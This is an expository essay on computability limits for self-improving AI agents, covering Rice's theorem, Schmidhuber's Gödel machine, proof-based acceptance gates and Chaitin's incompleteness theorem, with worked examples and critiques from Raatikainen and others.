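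Yampolskiy himself describes the search as selecting a program that can be proved to be an improvement, so it can skip every program it cannot judge. Rice's theorem implies that no such search can correctly sort all programs, but it does not imply that the search will fail to find a good one.

Designing a program with a specific goal in mind is not enough to avoid the problem, although Yampolskiy says it is. Someone could deliberately write the search for the odd number, and nobody knows whether it halts. Designing a program together with an argument that it works does help.

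Rice's theorem also implies nothing about the speed of self-improvement. A 2023 mailing-list post, *Runaway AI not likely*, claims that the theorem limits how quickly an AI can make itself more intelligent, because the AI cannot predict whether new code will work on all inputs or loop forever. Testing takes time, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much. An agent can also use a timer to escape endless loops by stopping the new program and restoring the old one.

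A similar dispute concerns safety. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can guarantee that a superintelligent system is safe, because such a system might run any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge accepts the mathematics in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It illustrates the proof with a short program that runs a second program and, if the second program halts, calls an unsafe function. But CSER objects that engineers need to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and can design a system that does not run arbitrary programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

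This reply is right about the theorem, but CSER also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The search for the odd number takes no such effort to write. Nobody has predicted its outcome or shown that it is unpredictable in principle.

One can also build programs whose properties are known from the start. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They also point out that combining operations from a finite set, each proved aligned, produces infinitely many systems that are proved aligned.

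### Limits on memory and time

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need, but real computers have finite memory. A deterministic program with 300 bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^300 possible states. It must halt or return to an earlier state within 2^300 steps, so its halting problem is decidable. But 2^300 is about 10^90, far too many steps to run. Whether a system behaves safely on every finite hardware configuration is again undecidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* derives this from Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure.

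*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as good enough performance over a distribution of tasks within a resource budget. It uses Rice's theorem to prove that no program can correctly certify this for every agent, and concludes that self-improvement based on such certification is "ill-posed".

However, Rice's theorem applies to all programs, while Majumdar's agents are only those that respect the budget. The program c in the proof first runs an arbitrary program a, which may take longer than the budget allows. In that case c is not one of Majumdar's agents, and the proof fails. If there are finitely many tasks with known probabilities, and a limit on the computation for each, a program can run the agent on all of them and calculate its score.

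Part of the result still holds, by a different argument. Suppose that there are infinitely many tasks and that the budget allows somewhat more than n steps on task n. Consider an agent that solves task n unless a given program a halts within n steps. This agent stays within its budget, and it solves every task only if a never halts. So no program can decide, for every agent within the budget, whether it solves all tasks. But an agent that wants to improve itself only needs to evaluate the successor it is considering, not every possible agent, so it does not follow that its plan is ill-posed.

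Fox (2024) concludes more cautiously that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Whether the theorem applies depends on how one defines the trait. It can apply to "never outputs a certain command", which is extensional (it depends only on the machine's input-output behavior), but not to "never uses more than a gigabyte of memory", which depends on how the machine computes its output.

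### Questions that remain answerable

Rice's theorem leaves room for several kinds of test:

- A test of one particular program, such as the two-line proof that a program that always outputs 1 beats p.
- A test of the code's text. A gate can check whether a candidate is shorter than 1,000 bits, or differs from p only in a table of constants.
- A test of behaviour within a time limit. A gate can run a candidate for a million steps and see what it does, and this makes a correct search possible for a bounded score.
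- A gate that is only sound or only complete. Rejecting everything is sound and accepting everything is complete, but there are more useful examples.

Suppose again that J(p) = 2 and that a gate runs each candidate for a million steps on each of the four tasks. If it accepts only candidates that complete at least three tasks in that time, it is sound but not complete, because it rejects candidates that would have completed a third task later. If it rejects only candidates that halt with a wrong answer on at least two tasks, it is complete, since the candidates it rejects can score at most 2, but it is not sound, because it accepts candidates that run forever.

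An agent can use both gates together. A candidate that the sound gate accepts is better than p, and one that the complete gate rejects is not. If the sound gate rejects a candidate and the complete gate accepts it, the agent does not know whether it is better, as with the candidate that outputs 1 on task 0 and searches for the odd number on the other three. A longer time limit would settle more cases, but any fixed limit would leave some candidates unsettled. The agent can still find a proof for some of these.

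## Searching for a proof before each rewrite

An agent can keep its current program until it has proved that a replacement is worth adopting. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way. It runs a problem solver and a proof search side by side, and it can rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof search.

### Parts of the machine

The machine's first program, p, has two main parts. The initial problem solver reads inputs from the environment, produces outputs and collects rewards. It can be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it does not have to be good. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are useful.

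The proofs start from axioms that p contains. There are six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. For example, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by 1 unless a certain bit signals a jump.
- Reward axioms give the costs of instructions and outputs and the value of inputs. For example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
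- Environment axioms limit how inputs can depend on earlier outputs.
- Arithmetic and probability axioms allow proofs about uncertain future rewards.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at the start, including the code of p.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The program p can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own code.

The usual utility function is the expected total reward from the current step t to the end of the machine's life:

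u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(end)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t. Searching for proofs takes steps too, so u includes the cost of the search.

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A proof technique can read any part of memory. It writes a proposed rewrite into an area called switchprog, as a program that carries out the rewrite when run. The technique then builds a proof line by line. It can append an axiom, apply an inference rule to earlier lines, delete a line or record an observation. No instruction can append an invalid line, so every finished proof is valid.

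An observation is a line such as "at step 7,775,555, memory cells 6 to 9 contained 1001". It needs no derivation, because the machine has just read those cells. The machine can therefore run a program and use the output in a proof, which is sometimes faster than deriving the output from the axioms. The instruction records nothing about cells that change while the machine reads them, such as those that keep track of the reading.

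The searcher is looking for a proof of a target theorem:

u(at step t₁, if switchbit = 1) > u(at step t₁, if switchbit = 0)

The switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0. If it is 1, switchprog takes over at step t₁; otherwise, p and its search for other rewrites continue. The theorem refers to a future step because checking the result and switching take time.

### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose that the machine lives for 1,000,000 steps and earns one point per step for each of the four tasks in the earlier example that its solver completes. The initial solver completes two. A rewrite could go as follows:

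1. At step 40,000, the searcher starts a proof technique that reads the solver's code. The technique writes a switchprog that replaces the solver with a program that always outputs 1. The switchprog also deletes the searcher, since no solver can earn more than 4 points per step. Running it takes 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing.
2. The technique builds a proof of the target theorem for t₁ = 50,000.
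3. At step 48,000, the technique finishes the proof and calls an instruction named `check()`. This confirms that the last line is a target theorem and that enough time remains before step 50,000, then sets the switchbit to 1. If the proof had taken until step 50,001, `check()` would have done nothing, and the machine would have needed a proof for a later step.
4. At step 50,000, switchprog takes over and replaces the solver.

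The proof has to compare switching with not switching. Switching earns nothing for 100 steps and then 4 points in each of the remaining 949,900, for a total of 3,799,600. Not switching earns 2 points per step until a later rewrite takes effect and at most 4 per step after that, so it could earn at least as much if that rewrite took effect within 200 steps. The technique therefore has to prove that the searcher cannot complete another rewrite that quickly. It can try to do so because the axioms describe the searcher's code. It does not have to work out which rewrites the searcher would eventually find.

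### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that whenever the machine makes a rewrite after proving a target theorem, starting the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. This holds for any utility function that the machine's theory T can express, assuming T is consistent.

The proof compares the machine's two options at step t₁, running switchprog and continuing to search. The utility of continuing includes the effects of every rewrite the searcher might find later, even if there are infinitely many. Switching must be worth more than continuing, because otherwise the target theorem would be false and T would not have proved it.

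The proof is short because the target theorem already states the conclusion. Schmidhuber points out that comparing a rewrite with "continue" also means comparing it with all later rewrites. The machine therefore does not accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one later. The theorem does not imply that the new program is the best of all programs, or even that it is better than every program the searcher would have found. A better program may take too long to find.

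Zhang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for a different design. Their program repeatedly simulates itself for a fixed number of steps and searches the record of the simulation for a proof of a target theorem. If it finds one, it applies the rewrite. They show that these programs make the same sequence of rewrites as Gödel machines. The guarantee carries over because it depends on the target theorem having a proof, not on how a machine finds it.

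Consistency is too weak an assumption, however, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic has a proof of 0 = 1" and still have a consistent theory. Let z be a program that, on each of the four tasks, searches for such a proof and outputs 1 if it finds one. The enlarged theory proves that z completes all four tasks, which is the highest possible score, but z completes none because no such proof exists. A machine that used this theory and counted completed tasks without a time limit could replace a working program with z.

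The theorem requires T to be sound, at least for target theorems. Consistency is enough in one special case, where the lifetime is a known number of steps and true axioms completely describe a deterministic environment, because the comparison is then a finite calculation. A theory with basic arithmetic proves the correct result of every finite calculation, so it could prove a wrong result only if it were inconsistent.

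False axioms about the environment cause a similar problem. Suppose the machine has an axiom that a lever gives 3 points, but the lever gives none. The axiom may be consistent with all the others until the machine presses the lever. The observation then makes the theory inconsistent, so the machine can prove any statement from it. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms can avoid this, since a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without contradicting the theory. Probabilistic axioms may still give inaccurate predictions.

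### What the optimum depends on

"Globally optimal" is relative to four things:

- The theory. With too few axioms, the machine proves no target theorem and never changes. With false ones, it may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.
- The utility function. The machine can replace even this, but only if it proves that the replacement has higher utility according to the current function. It cannot adopt a new function just because the new function promises large rewards.
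- The resources. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying. It can choose the details of the route later.
- The initial searcher. A slower searcher makes it easier for a switch to count as optimal, because waiting is worth less.

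In the earlier example with 1,000 steps left, adopting the 3-point program s was better than searching for a 4-point one only if the search needed more than 500 further steps. Two machines with the same theory, utility function and lifetime can therefore make opposite choices because one has a faster searcher, and both choices can be globally optimal.

### Sharing time among proof techniques

The simplest searcher would list all proofs in order of length, so the time needed to find a proof would grow exponentially with its length. Schmidhuber's initial searcher instead lists proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs. A short technique can generate a long proof, for example by using a loop to repeat an argument for a thousand cases, so the technique may be much easier to find than the proof.

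Schmidhuber calls his method bias-optimal proof search. The bias is a probability P(w) for each technique w. If there are K possible instructions, a technique with l instructions can have the probability K^(−l). The search runs in numbered phases. In phase i, it takes each technique with a probability of at least 2^(−i) in turn, runs it for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, and then undoes its changes to temporary memory.

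With only two instructions, the techniques get the following numbers of steps:

| Length of technique | Phase 10 | Phase 20 | Phase 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instructions | 32 | 32,768 | 33,554,432 |
| 10 instructions | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 instructions | Not run | 1 | 1,024 |

Each technique marks its own end, so none is the beginning of another. The probabilities of all the techniques therefore add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, not counting the time for undoing changes. For example, a technique with 20 instructions that takes 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem succeeds in phase 30. By the end of that phase, the search has taken at most about 2.1 billion steps, roughly two million times as many as the technique takes by itself.

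This factor depends on the length of the technique, not on the difficulty of the task. If a technique proves theorems of difficulty k in k² steps, the search takes at most a constant times k² steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity. The constant can be enormous, but the Gödel machine can reduce it by rewriting its searcher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time the rewrite takes. The earlier search methods of Levin and Hutter use a fixed search procedure.

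Rerunning the same techniques in each phase can still be useful. A technique can read the machine's current inputs, so it may produce a different proof when it starts at a different time.

If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can also reuse what worked. Schmidhuber describes an extension that spends half its time on techniques that start with the most recent successful one, and the other half on new techniques. If a technique has probability P and needs t steps, the extension finds it within about 8 × t/P steps. For a technique with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that needs 1,000 steps, the limit is about 8 million steps.

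### Limits that Schmidhuber accepts

Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful from its axioms. With limited resources, it also misses improvements whose proofs need too much time or memory. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem and so keeps its initial solver for life. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) refers to Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem when describing these cases.

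Schmidhuber doubts that Rice's theorem matters much in practice, because it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This is a good reply to the charge that only trivial improvements are provable. If the lifetime is known and the environment is deterministic and completely described, every true target theorem can be proved by working step by step through the futures with and without the rewrite.

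But such a proof would come too late, because simulating the rest of its own lifetime would take the machine at least that long. A useful proof has to be shorter than the computation whose outcome it proves, and nothing guarantees that one exists. Proof length is therefore the main limit for a machine with a finite lifetime.

### Why a proof-based gate misses improvements

The limits are stricter for a score without a time limit, such as the earlier score J, which is 1 for programs that output 1 on input 0 and 0 for all others. A proof-based gate accepts a candidate q as a replacement for p if the proposal includes a valid proof, in a fixed sound theory T, that J(q) > J(p). Checking a proof takes finite time, so the gate always halts, and because T is sound, it accepts only improvements.

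Moser and colleagues show that this gate cannot be complete. The pairs (p, q) that it can accept are computably enumerable, because a machine can check each finite text in turn and print the corresponding pair whenever the text is a valid proof.

The pairs (p, q) in which q really is better than p are not computably enumerable. Let q be the program "print 1". Then q is better than p exactly when p does not output 1 on input 0, so a machine that listed all such pairs would also let us list all programs that do not output 1 on input 0. We can already list the programs that do output 1 on input 0. With both lists, we could decide for every program whether it outputs 1 on input 0, which Rice's theorem rules out.

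The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, we could complete its list by adding the missing pairs.

In every pair that the gate misses, p runs forever on input 0, and the missing proof is a proof that it never halts. If p halted with another output, a record of its run would prove that it fails, just as a record of q's run proves that q succeeds.

For example, let p search through all proofs in T for one that ends in 0 = 1, and output 1 if it finds one. T is sound, so p searches forever and J(p) = 0. Replacing p with "print 1" is an improvement. But a proof of this in T would also prove that p's search never succeeds, and therefore that T is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof, so the gate can never accept the replacement.

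Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change it can prove harmless. This solves the problem for J. "Print 1" has the highest possible score, so T can prove that this program is at least as good as p without proving anything about p's search. However, the gate also accepts replacements that bring no improvement.

The relaxed version does not help when the better program does not complete every task. Suppose that p completes tasks 0 and 1 and searches for a contradiction in T on tasks 2 and 3, again outputting 1 if it finds one. Suppose also that s completes tasks 0, 1 and 2, one more than p. To prove even that s is at least as good as p, T would have to prove that p does not complete all four tasks, which again requires a proof that T is consistent.

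An agent can avoid these cases by using programs that halt on every task. If p halts on all four tasks, T can prove p's exact score and every real improvement over p. The agent may lose this advantage if its successor runs forever on some task. With infinitely many tasks, T may also be unable to prove that q completes all of them.

### Whether people could do better

Schmidhuber says the limits of provability should not worry us, because if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is true of people who reason from the same axioms as the machine, because they cannot find a proof that those axioms don't allow.

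People can, however, use other axioms. Anyone who trusts T enough to let it control an agent's rewrites should also believe that T is consistent, and can therefore conclude that "print 1" is better than the search for a contradiction. If they add the consistency of T to the machine's axioms, the machine can prove this too, but a search for a contradiction in the enlarged theory creates the same problem again. Schmidhuber mentions that a Gödel machine might change its own axioms, but in his example the new axioms follow from the old ones, so they can make proofs shorter without letting the machine prove anything new.

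People also act on evidence without proofs. An engineer who has watched the search run for a year without output would probably replace it with "print 1", and would lose nothing. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" also relies on evidence. It lets a program modify itself and later undoes any changes that were not followed by faster rewards.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof for each update with a statistical certificate. One process proposes updates and a separate one confirms them. Each update is allotted a share of a risk limit that covers the whole series, and is accepted only if the evidence is strong enough for that share. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof, and that users must trade off mistaken updates, missed improvements and the resources spent on testing.

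A Gödel machine can also use some evidence, since it can record observations and its utility is an expected value. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) classifies it as an ordinary utility maximiser, except that it requires proof instead of calculation. The book adds that such agents must assume a prior distribution over environments. This prior covers uncertainty about the environment but not about whether a program halts. The program's code and the hardware axioms determine whether it halts, so under standard probability theory the probability that it halts is 0 or 1, even if the machine cannot prove which. Without further axioms, the machine cannot treat a year without output as evidence that the search will never end.

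Schmidhuber's reply therefore holds only when an improvement has to be certain. People can make useful changes that a Gödel machine has to ignore, though some of their changes will be mistakes.

### Attempts to build one

Nobody has published a full implementation of a Gödel machine. The interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) describes an attempt at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber worked. Steunebrink's design had a solver, a searcher, and a scheduler that divided time between the two. The searcher could rewrite all three.

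Steunebrink had built a platform for this called Sleight. It lets a running program inspect and change its own code, its variables and its list of unfinished function calls. On an average desktop computer, a program could do this at any of about 50 million points per second. He considered this part of the problem solved, but described the Gödel machine as "currently ongoing work". The group was still writing a program for Sleight that would encode the rules Sleight follows when it runs programs.

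He expected the proofs to be a difficult test for automated theorem provers. Provers usually reason about something that stays the same while they run, but here the subject includes the running prover. He also named a possible obstacle in Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. He was not very optimistic that someone could write such a program, start it and wait for the results. He thought that people might have to spend a long time interacting with AI systems, testing and correcting them, much as they do with children.

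Most later systems do not require proof that a change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems use statistical estimates or external benchmarks instead. These include the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley Gödel Machine, both named after Schmidhuber's design.

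## What Chaitin's theorem says about proofs of optimality

With some scores, an agent can prove every improvement it finds and still be unable to prove that it has found the best program. This can happen if the score rewards short code, because a fixed theory can prove that a program is the shortest one for its job in only finitely many cases. This limit follows from Chaitin's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

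### The theorem and its proof

For every sound theory T, there is a number L such that T does not prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. Yet K(x) > L holds for all but finitely many strings, because fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have at most L bits and each outputs at most one string.

To prove this, let the proof lister be a program that prints every theorem of T, by going through all finite texts and checking which are valid proofs. Let b be a program that contains the proof lister and does the following:

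1. Run the proof lister until it prints a theorem of the form "K(x) > L" for some particular string x.
2. Output x and halt.

Let L be the length of b in bits. If b finds a theorem of the form "K(x) > L" for a specific x, it outputs x, so K(x) is at most L. But T is sound, so K(x) is greater than L. This is a contradiction, so b searches forever and T proves no such theorem.

For this to work, b needs its own length, L. It can calculate L = N + c by measuring the proof lister, which has N bits, and adding c, the length of the rest of its code. The rest of the code is the same for every theory, so c does not depend on T. The candidate that defeats a gate needs its entire code, whereas b needs only its length.

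Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, obtains the constant in a slightly different way. He uses a machine C whose input is k zeros, a 1 and the N-bit proof lister. C searches for a theorem "K(x) > n" where n is at least N + 2k + 1, the length of this input plus k. If a universal machine needs s extra bits to simulate C, setting k = s gives it a program of at most N + 2s + 1 bits, which is too short to output an x with K(x) > n. This gives c = 2s + 1.

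Chaitin based the proof on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in under thirteen words". The phrase has twelve words, so it seems to name a number that it cannot name. The paradox disappears if the number is instead one that can be proved to have no short program, because the search for such a number may never end.

Consistency is enough for the theorem if T contains basic arithmetic. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states it for every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q), a very weak theory of addition and multiplication. If b output a string x, T could prove that it did, and therefore that K(x) is at most L. T would also have proved that K(x) is greater than L, so it would be inconsistent.

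### An example with numbers

Suppose that T has a proof lister of 10,000 bits and that the rest of b takes 1,000 bits. Then L = 11,000.

There are 2^20,000 strings of 20,000 bits, and fewer than 2^11,001 of them have a complexity of at most 11,000. These make up less than 2^(−8,999) of the total, or less than one in 10^2,700. If we toss a coin 20,000 times, the resulting string almost certainly has a complexity above 11,000, but T cannot prove this for that string or any other.

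Although T cannot prove that any particular string of 20,000 bits has a complexity above 11,000, it can prove that almost all of them do. The counting argument uses only basic arithmetic, which T contains.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* shows that a program can compute a suitable L from a description of T. But no program can take any number L and return a string with complexity above L. If one existed, we could give it the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. The program and these 20 bits, with a little code to combine them, would then be a short description of a string whose complexity should be above 1,000,000. As L increases, the description would grow much more slowly than L, so the program would eventually be wrong.

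### Elegant programs

Every string has at least one elegant program (one with no shorter equivalent), so there are infinitely many elegant programs. To show that T can identify only finitely many of them, we change the search program b so that it does the following:

1. Run the proof lister until it prints a theorem "q is elegant" for a program q longer than b.
2. Run q and return its output.

If b found such a q, b would be a shorter program with the same output, so q would not be elegant. T therefore cannot prove that any program longer than b is elegant. The argument also works for programs that take inputs, if we call q elegant when no shorter program computes the same function. Here b finds q and then runs it on the input b received.

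In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin (1997) wrote this search as a working program in his own version of LISP, a language in which programs are expressions that have values. He measures length in characters, and his search adds 410 characters to the proof lister. So a theory with a proof lister of N characters cannot prove that any expression longer than N + 410 characters is elegant.

Chaitin had the argument in 1970 and says the programming took him 25 years. One obstacle was that a proof lister never finishes, so a LISP program that evaluates it in the ordinary way never gets a result. He added an instruction called `try`, which runs an expression for a limited time and returns whatever it has printed by then. The search program uses `try` with longer and longer limits until it finds a suitable theorem.

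In the tutorial version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, where the constant is 419, Chaitin gives an example of a false theory whose only theorem is that the number 10^439, written out in full, is elegant. This number has 440 digits, and the expression that lists the theorem has 20 characters. The search program therefore has 20 + 419 = 439 characters, one fewer than the number. It finds the theorem and returns the number, so the 440-character expression is not elegant. With a sound theory, the same program would find nothing.

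The constant depends on the language. It is 378 characters in an earlier version of *The Limits of Mathematics*. Two other versions use a notation with fewer parentheses and have constants of 187 characters (*Alternative Version*) and 163 characters (*Third Version*). For complexity measured in bits, Chaitin's 1994 summary of the course gives constants between 735 and 2,359 for four dialects.

### When optimal means elegant

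Suppose an agent has to output a fixed string x. A program that does this scores 1 divided by its length in bits, and any other program scores 0. The best programs are exactly the elegant programs for x. Chaitin's theorem applies directly to this score, but Rice's theorem does not, because length is not an extensional property.

Let L be 11,000 for statements about both complexity and elegance. Suppose K(x) is 20,000 and the agent starts with a program of 30,000 bits. Whenever the agent finds a shorter program that outputs x, it can prove the improvement by running that program. It can run all shorter programs in parallel, so it will eventually find one with 20,000 bits. The agent then has the best possible program but cannot prove this, because some shorter programs are still running and it cannot prove in T that none of them will output x.

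The proof-based gate from the previous section misses improvements for some scores, but here it misses none once the agent has a program that outputs x. The agent's only problem is that it cannot determine when to stop searching. A Gödel machine may not need to determine this, since with a limited lifetime it might prove that switching now is better than searching further without proving that the new program is elegant.

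The theorem also leaves open what T can prove about programs shorter than L. One of Chaitin's examples is a theory whose only theorem is the true statement that the one-character expression `a` is elegant.

### Other scores

Many scores do not reward short code. In the example with four tasks, suppose a program outputs 1 on every task and also contains 50,000 bits of code that it never runs. The program is much longer than L, but a short proof shows that it completes all four tasks and that no program can do better.

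To apply Chaitin's theorem to another score, we have to show that a proof of optimality would lead to a proof of "K(x) > L" for some string x. Suppose a program has to output a 20,000-bit string and its score is the complexity of that string. T can prove by counting that some string of this length has a complexity of at least 20,000, since there are fewer than 2^20,000 programs shorter than 20,000 bits. If T could also prove that a program q has the highest possible score, it could prove that the output of q has a complexity of at least 20,000. But with L = 11,000, T cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above 11,000, so it cannot prove that any program is optimal for this score.

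Legg uses a similar argument for programs that learn to predict sequences, and estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and reference machine. If a score has no such connection with complexity, Chaitin's theorem does not imply that optimality is unprovable.

### Reasoning about longer programs

Chaitin's theorem rules out only proofs that a string has high complexity or that a long program has no shorter equivalent. A theory T with a 10,000-bit proof lister can still prove many facts about a million-bit program. If the program halts, T can prove what it outputs. T can also prove that a program is not elegant if a shorter one halts with the same output.

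Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, encourages the broader reading. He argues that a theorem cannot contain more information than the axioms it is derived from, and says that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, objects that this confuses a theorem's own complexity with the complexity it attributes to something else. The claim is false if it is about the complexity of the theorems themselves. From the short axiom that everything equals itself, we can derive "x = x" for a random string x of a million bits, and this theorem has a complexity of about a million bits.

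A version of Chaitin's principle does hold for a different measure of complexity, which Calude and Jürgensen define in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* Under this measure, the theorems of a suitable theory are never much more complex than the theory. They also prove that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows. This result is about all true sentences, but an agent needs to prove only a few particular ones, and it can choose its successor so that they are easy to prove.

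An informal sketch from an online forum applies the weight metaphor to self-improvement. An agent starts with a 10 kg program and learns 10 kg of facts, so it weighs 20 kg. This lets it prove that a successor with a 12 kg program is trustworthy. The agent then hands over to the successor, which keeps 8 kg of the facts and so also weighs 20 kg. The larger program is supposed to learn faster from the same amount of data.

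One objection was that an agent able to prove all this about the 12 kg program must already be more powerful than that program, so it gains nothing by switching. The author replied that the old program could still learn more slowly. This is a fair answer, because a program can be simple enough to prove theorems about and still be better at a task than the program that proves them.

Another objection was that the agent can't learn the facts it needs by running programs. Proving that something has high complexity depends on knowing that certain programs run forever, and running a program never shows this. The author replied that a long run without output at least makes it more likely that the program never halts. This is evidence but not proof, and others in the discussion pointed out that some programs run for an extremely long time before halting.

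A more basic problem with the sketch is also that its figure of 12 kg does not follow from Chaitin's theorem, which sets no maximum weight for the programs an agent can reason about. A 10 kg agent may be able to prove that a 100 kg successor is better if the successor is simple to analyse. If the proof requires a lower bound on complexity, Chaitin's limit applies to that bound, whatever the successor weighs.

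### What L measures

Chaitin interpreted L as showing how powerful a theory is. Michiel van Lambalgen criticised this view in 1989, arguing, according to Raatikainen, that L depends only on what a theory proves about complexity, which may be a small part of what it proves. Infinitely many theories of increasing strength between Peano arithmetic and the set theory ZF have the same least possible L.

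Raatikainen argues that the least L also depends heavily on how we number programs. He measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list instead of its length. For any theory, he constructs a list in which the least L is 0. Program 0 in this list searches for a proof in the theory of "K(x) > 0" for some x, and outputs x if it finds one. If it found one, K(x) would be 0 and the proved statement would be false, so a sound theory can't prove any such statement. If we construct the list for ZFC, the least L is also 0 for every weaker theory.

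He can also make L as large as he likes. Suppose that program 1 prints the axioms of a theory, programs 2 to 1,000,000 obviously do nothing, and program 1,000,001 outputs "1". The theory can then prove that the complexity of "1" is over a million, although its axioms have a complexity of 1.

Raatikainen admits that these lists are artificial. They do not refute the bound L = N + c, because c can be very large for an artificial list. In a normal programming language such as Chaitin's LISP, c is small and the bound is informative. But Raatikainen also has objections that do not depend on artificial lists.

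The length of a theory is a poor measure of its strength. A million axioms such as "5,831 = 5,831" are weaker than the single axiom that everything equals itself. Raatikainen adds that ZFC seems simpler to state than primitive recursive arithmetic, though ZFC is much stronger. Adding complicated definitions also makes a theory longer, but it doesn't change what the theory can prove in its original language, so its least L stays the same.

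A larger L does not mean a stronger theory either. Second-order arithmetic (Z₂) is strong enough for ordinary mathematics. Suppose that Z₂ cannot prove "K(x) > 11,000" for any string x. We can extend the weak theory Q with a finite list of true axioms, one for each program of up to 11,000 bits that never halts, stating that the program never halts. The extended theory can prove "K(x) > 11,000" for every x for which it is true, because it can verify the output of each program of up to 11,000 bits that halts and has an axiom for each one that doesn't. Its L is therefore larger than that of Z₂, but it can prove hardly any mathematics, as Raatikainen points out for a similar extension of Q.

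To prove "K(x) > L", T has to prove that no program of up to L bits outputs x. T can sometimes prove that a program does not output x without proving that it never halts. For example, if a program searches for a contradiction in T and outputs 0 when it finds one, T cannot prove that the search is endless but can prove that the program does not output 5. Raatikainen is therefore not quite right to conclude that the least L is the number of the first non-halting program that T cannot prove is non-halting.

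Raatikainen is right, however, that Chaitin's method does not always find the least L. No program can compute it for every theory. For any program a, there is a theory that has the axioms of Q, plus the extra axioms above if a halts. A machine can list this theory's theorems by running a at the same time. The theory's least L is larger if a halts than if it does not, so a program that computed the least L for every theory would solve the halting problem.

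An agent should therefore treat N + c as an upper bound on the length of programs its theory can prove elegant. The theory may also fail to prove elegance for much shorter programs.

### Adding axioms

If T cannot prove a true statement, we can add it as an axiom. How much this raises the ceiling depends on how many bits the axiom adds to the proof lister.

Adding the axiom "T is consistent" takes few bits, because the proof lister already contains a description of T. If it takes 200 bits, the ceiling rises from 11,000 to 11,200. This axiom lets an agent replace the earlier search for a contradiction with "print 1". A short axiom can therefore make important improvements provable while barely raising the ceiling on proofs of elegance.

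An agent cannot get around the ceiling by generating its own axioms. If it uses a fixed program to generate them, we can combine this program with the proof lister to get a single lister for all the theories the agent will ever use. The length of this combined lister sets a permanent ceiling. To go beyond it, the agent needs information from outside, such as data or random numbers.

An agent with a ceiling of 11,000 can use coin tosses to prove a statement beyond it. Suppose the agent produces a string x with 20,000 tosses and adds the axiom "K(x) > 15,000", which has a chance below 2^(−4,999) of being false. The new proof lister has to contain x, so it is about 20,000 bits longer and its ceiling is about 31,000. The new axiom is of little use for other strings unless they are closely related to x.

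Chaitin describes a much more useful axiom, which states how many programs of up to n bits halt. For example, there are 1,023 programs of up to 9 bits, counting the empty one. If we know that exactly 700 of them halt, we can run them all side by side until 700 have halted, and conclude that the other 323 never will. We then know the output of every program that halts, so we can identify all the elegant ones.

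The same method works for any n, and the axiom takes about n bits. Chaitin proves that no axioms can do this with substantially fewer bits. By adding about 20,000 bits of axioms, an agent could therefore prove that each elegant program of up to 20,000 bits is elegant.

The right number is hard to find because no program can compute it for every n. If the number in the axiom is 701 instead of 700, the agent waits forever for one more program to halt. If it is 699, the agent may conclude that a program never halts when it eventually will, and may then wrongly "prove" that a longer program is elegant. Even with the right number, the last program may take an extremely long time to halt.

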